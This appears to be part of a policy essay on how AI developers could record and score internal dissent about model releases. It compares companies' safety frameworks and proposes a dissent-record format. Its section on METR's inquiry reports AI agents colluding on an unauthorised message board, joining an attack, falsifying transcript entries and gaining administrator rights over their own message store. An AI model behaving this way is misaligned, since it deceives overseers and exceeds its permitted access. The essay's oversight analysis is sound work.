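### Why one outcome cannot settle who judged better

After releasing a model, a company can compare what happened with the forecasts of people who disagreed about it. A common way to score a probability forecast is to write the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, subtract the forecast, and square the difference, so a lower score is better.

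| Forecast | Squared error if the attack happens | Squared error if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9604 | 0.0004 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

If no attack follows, the majority scores better. But if the true risk was 30%, there would still be no attack 70% of the time, so the majority would usually score better despite having the worse forecast. If an attack does follow, the two worried reviewers score better, even if the true risk was 2% and the company was unlucky.

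More cases would help. Over many releases, the 30% forecast has the lower average error if attacks follow more than 16% of them. With ten comparable releases, two or more attacks would favour the minority, and one or none would favour the majority. This test would pick the right side 85% of the time if the true risk was 30%, and 98% if it was 2%. But no developer can count on ten comparable releases, because its models and safeguards keep changing, and developers should not wait for two serious attacks to learn whose judgement to trust.

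Reviewers can build a track record sooner by also forecasting things the company will know within weeks, such as the result of a repeated test. The company has to keep each person's forecast. If it stores only the average, nobody can score the individuals, and people's memories of what they predicted tend to drift towards what happened.

### What developers' own rules require

The published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all call for some record of how the company judged a model's risks. None requires the company to record minority views separately or to publish them. The companies may do more in practice than their rules require.

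| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff must write down | The Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning | A risk report, with internal feedback on it | A case that the model is safe enough |
| Who must receive internal criticism | Not specified | Chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board and trust | Not specified |
| What other staff can read | A summary, on request | The full report for at least 200 people, a lightly redacted one for most others | Not specified |
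| Separate record of minority views | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Publication of minority views | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff send the Safety Advisory Group a report of the test results, including observations that should affect how the group interprets them. The company documents the group's decision and reasoning. Any employee can ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The reviewer in the disputed-threshold case could use this right to check whether her argument had been included, but she could not insist on a correction if it had been left out.

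A group member's disagreement can also go unrecorded. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and the chair, the chair makes the group's final decisions, and the leadership can decide without the group. Members have no stated right to attach a separate opinion. The board's safety committee can demand information and the board can reverse a decision, but directors are unlikely to ask about a disagreement they don't know about.

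Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026. By November it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. The people who write a safety case argue for one side, so a company that relies on safety cases has a greater need for a written counter-argument.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets Californian and European law. Under the framework, the company records why it finds a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. This is a good rule because it requires the majority to say in advance what would prove it wrong. The company could easily ask the same of dissenters.

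Anthropic has a clearer process for getting written criticism to its leaders. Its staff draft a risk report every three to six months and ask colleagues to look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. Anthropic sends that feedback with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. After they approve the report, they pass both to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. Objections should therefore reach people who can act on them, but the policy does not guarantee that those people will see the reviewer's own words, and it does not require anyone to reply. The board and trust normally receive the feedback after the chief executive has decided. They must approve the report themselves only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create.

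Anthropic also has a rule for publishing disagreement by external reviewers. A reviewer must address whether it disagrees with the report's key claims and why, and Anthropic asks it to publish its findings. The reviewer must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish any concern about the report or the company. Anthropic must commission such a review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request one. An employee with the same criticism has no comparable route to publication.

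Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model family, but its risk reports come out on a separate schedule, so a reviewer who objects to a release between two reports may have no feedback round to join. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still depend largely on what the company reports about itself.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case once a model reaches a "critical capability level". A corporate governance body has to find the case adequate before general release. The framework does not specify how that body should record its members' reasons or a divided vote.

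*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers, including these three, against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance was 20%. A company that adopted the best practice found at any of its peers would have scored 75%, a bigger gap than in any other area. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. The scores were based on written commitments, so a company with careful habits but a vague document would have scored badly.

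### What METR could reconstruct after the Hugging Face incident

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is the best recent test of how much outsiders can learn from a developer's internal records. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, did the work for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

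They used these to establish what had happened, which nobody could have done from a system card. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to work out how the test would score them more than to steal the answers.

The investigators first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. A company's directors could check a dissent file in a similar way, by choosing 20 reviewers at random and asking whether the file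 contains what they wrote.

Agents had deliberately falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts, though all the cases METR found were small experiments. According to OpenAI, by 19 July, the day before staff copied the messages, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held them. METR thinks it unlikely that agents materially altered the messages but cannot rule it out.

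Three people could not read so much material in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. In one case, it summarised an agent's deceptive act without making clear that the act was malicious. METR had a second AI analyst check the episode, and it suggested that the first had overstated the problem. Developers increasingly use AI to write summaries, which can soften a finding even when the summariser has no reputation to protect.

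OpenAI set the dates the inquiry could cover and could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting choices, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have.

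That criticism of the terms is fair, but OpenAI did give METR more data each time it asked. METR also found a simple way to limit the harm from redaction. It stated at the front of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Anyone whose work a company edits could ask for the right to add such a statement.

The inquiry's seven questions were about the agents, the tests or the instructions, not what OpenAI's staff had known or argued about beforehand. Yet several researchers told METR that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The agents' logs cannot show whether anyone argued in June for stopping the tests until the company understood this behaviour, or whether everyone thought it harmless.

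METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR wants, including complete transcripts, use of the models involved, searches of the training data and interviews with staff. Interviews depend on staff remembering what happened and still being at the company. Within weeks of METR's report, OpenAI dismissed two of the employees who had worked on its own investigation, according to KJZZ. Investigators should therefore also be able to read the decision memos, with any objections and replies.

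### Disputes over suppressed research

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with colleagues about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and bias. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would discuss a leaving date if Google did not meet her conditions. Google said it was accepting her resignation, while she says it fired her. By her account, a manager read the criticisms to her from a document marked "privileged and confidential", so she could not study them.

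Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, replied that Gebru had given reviewers a day's notice when the rules required two weeks. He also said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, responded that reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. The paper came out in March 2021, so anyone can check Dean's criticism against it, but nobody outside Google can do the same with the reviewers' comments. If Google had given Gebru those comments and filed her answer, the scientific part of the dispute would have been fairly easy to judge.

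In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as facial analysis or the classification of people by race or political affiliation. A senior manager told researchers writing about recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide the real challenges. They later removed all references to Google products from their paper, though a draft had mentioned YouTube. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google AI, said the company was working to improve its review process. Medical journals ask authors to disclose what part a study's funder played in writing it. AI researchers could similarly state whether their employer requested changes to the findings.

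In September 2025 The Washington Post reported that four current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about research on children's safety in virtual reality. They said Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked this research after Frances Haugen's disclosures. Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, said his manager made him delete the recording of an interview in Germany in which a teenager said strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother through Meta's headset.

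Meta replied that the employees had combined a few examples to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. It also said that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. That requirement could justify destroying the recording, but it would not require Meta to destroy an anonymous note that a family had reported such an incident. A good record would contain that note, the lawyer's reason for the deletion and the researcher's objection, without identifying any child.

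The dispute at OpenAI concerns research that may never have reached a final draft. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left the company in September 2025. Wired reported that in a parting message he described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. Unnamed sources told the magazine that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic research, which covers disruption as well as benefits.

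Outsiders can hardly test this allegation, because they cannot count the papers a company decided not to write. Medicine dealt with a similar problem by having researchers register clinical trials before they know the results. An AI developer could keep an internal register of each study's question and start date, and give its board a yearly list of abandoned studies and the reasons they were stopped. Most would have been stopped for ordinary reasons such as poor data. If nearly all the abandoned studies had pointed to bad news for the company, the directors would have reason to investigate.

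### A dissent record, field by field

AI developers have no established standard for recording dissent. The design in the table combines ideas from the NRC's and NASA's procedures, the developers' own documents and ordinary forecasting practice. The examples come from the case of the disputed threshold, where the model has passed 18 exercises and needs to pass 12 more.

| Field | What it contains | Example |
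|---|---|---|
| Claim | One disputed statement, with the decision and model version | With simple tools, this model reaches the threshold of 30 |
| Evidence | The specific logs, and anything the author could not see | 28 of the 42 failures, listed by log number |
| Forecast | An event, a probability and a date | 80% chance that at least 12 of the 28 pass in a rerun by Friday |
| What would change the author's mind | A result, named in advance | Fewer than 12 pass |
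| Reply | A named decision-maker's answer, before the decision | We expect no more than five to pass, and will rerun them before release |
| Access rules | Who can read the record, and when | Panel, executives and directors now; a regulator on request |
| Tamper-evident storage | A way to detect later changes | Digital fingerprint held by the board's secretary |
| Review date | A date or event that reopens the question | After the rerun, and before the next model's release |

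In the rerun described earlier, nine of the 28 exercises passed. The reviewer had said that fewer than 12 would change her mind, so she should give up this claim, though she can file another about attackers who make more attempts. The majority was also wrong, because it had expected five at most. Someone who opens the file two years later will learn much more from the two predictions and the result than from the words "dissent rejected".

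The claim should make clear whether the author disputes a fact or a choice. A reviewer may accept that the risk is 2% and still think it is far too high for the benefit. No experiment will resolve that disagreement, so the reply should come from whoever has the authority to decide how much risk the company takes.

The reply is the most important field, and the one a busy executive is most likely to fill with a stock phrase such as "we considered this carefully". The executive should have to either say which evidence they reject and why, or accept the evidence and explain why they are going ahead anyway. The author can then add only one short response, so that the exchange doesn't go on forever.

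A simple way to make stored records tamper-evident is to compute a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, from the text of each one. If anyone changes a single character, the text will produce a different hash. Someone outside the team keeps the original hash, which does not reveal the text. If the company later has a legal duty to delete part of a record, it can log the deletion and the reason, so readers know that something is missing.

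OpenAI lists an uneditable log of agents' actions among the safeguards it might use against a misaligned model, and human objections deserve similar protection. After July 2026, it would be sensible to keep the records' fingerprints on a system that no AI agent can reach. Fingerprinting cannot show that a record was written honestly, and it doesn't help with objections that nobody filed.

Developers can schedule the review alongside work they already do. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its safety report, and it could reread the open dissents at the same meeting. Someone who took neither side in the disagreement should score the forecasts.

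The company can disclose a disagreement without publishing the whole record. For example, it could state in a system card that two of nine reviewers disagreed with a finding, describe the subject in a sentence, and confirm that the directors had read the dissenters' reasons. Readers would then know that the question was less settled than the conclusion suggests.

### Lawsuits, candour and dangerous detail

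A company's lawyers will point out that a plaintiff can demand these records. An employee's memo predicting a 30% chance of disaster would be very damaging if the disaster happened, and a jury might not care that seven colleagues had said 2%.

However, a company without dissent records still has emails and chat messages, and courts can demand those too. In 2020 Boeing released messages in which an employee had written that the 737 Max was "designed by clowns". A remark like that reaches the public with no evidence or answer attached. A dissent record at least includes the company's reasons, and a careful reply can help show that the company took the danger seriously. If the company had no good reply, the record will hurt it, but that prospect also gives executives a reason to think harder before the release.

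Some companies may try to protect the records by sending everything through a lawyer. In the United States, attorney–client privilege can shield a request for legal advice, but it does not cover the underlying facts. Courts can also reject a claim of privilege. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold certain communications about research on teenagers. She found that lawyers had advised staff in those communications to limit or block findings. Meta said these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any findings. A company can ask its lawyers for separate advice on a dissent, but the scientific record should not depend on their permission.

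There is better evidence for the worry that records discourage frank talk. In 1993, members of the committee that sets US interest rates (the FOMC) learned that transcripts of their meetings existed and would become public after five years. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members then became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) also found that less experienced members conformed more. But it found that they prepared better too, and judged the overall effect to be positive.

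Those officials knew that the public would eventually read everything they said. A developer can avoid much of this chilling effect by leaving ordinary meetings unrecorded and keeping only the forecasts and objections that people choose to file. It should also let people withdraw a dissent with a note explaining why, since they will hesitate to write down a doubt if they can never take it back. Some will still stay silent, but that seems a smaller loss than failing to keep the objections people do raise.

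Access to dangerous details should be more strictly limited. A reviewer who argues that a model can help make a biological weapon may need to quote the answer that convinced her. She should put that answer in a sealed annex that only a few specialists can open, and write the main record so that a director can follow the argument without it. The researcher worried about the training change could protect the company's training method in the same way.

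The collection as a whole is also sensitive, because a thief could use a file of every objection to a company's safeguards to find where they are weakest. The company should store it apart from its ordinary documents and log everyone who opens it. Regulators could read the most sensitive parts on the company's premises instead of taking copies. These precautions will delay some readers, so the company should name in advance the directors and outside investigators who can see everything at short notice after an incident.
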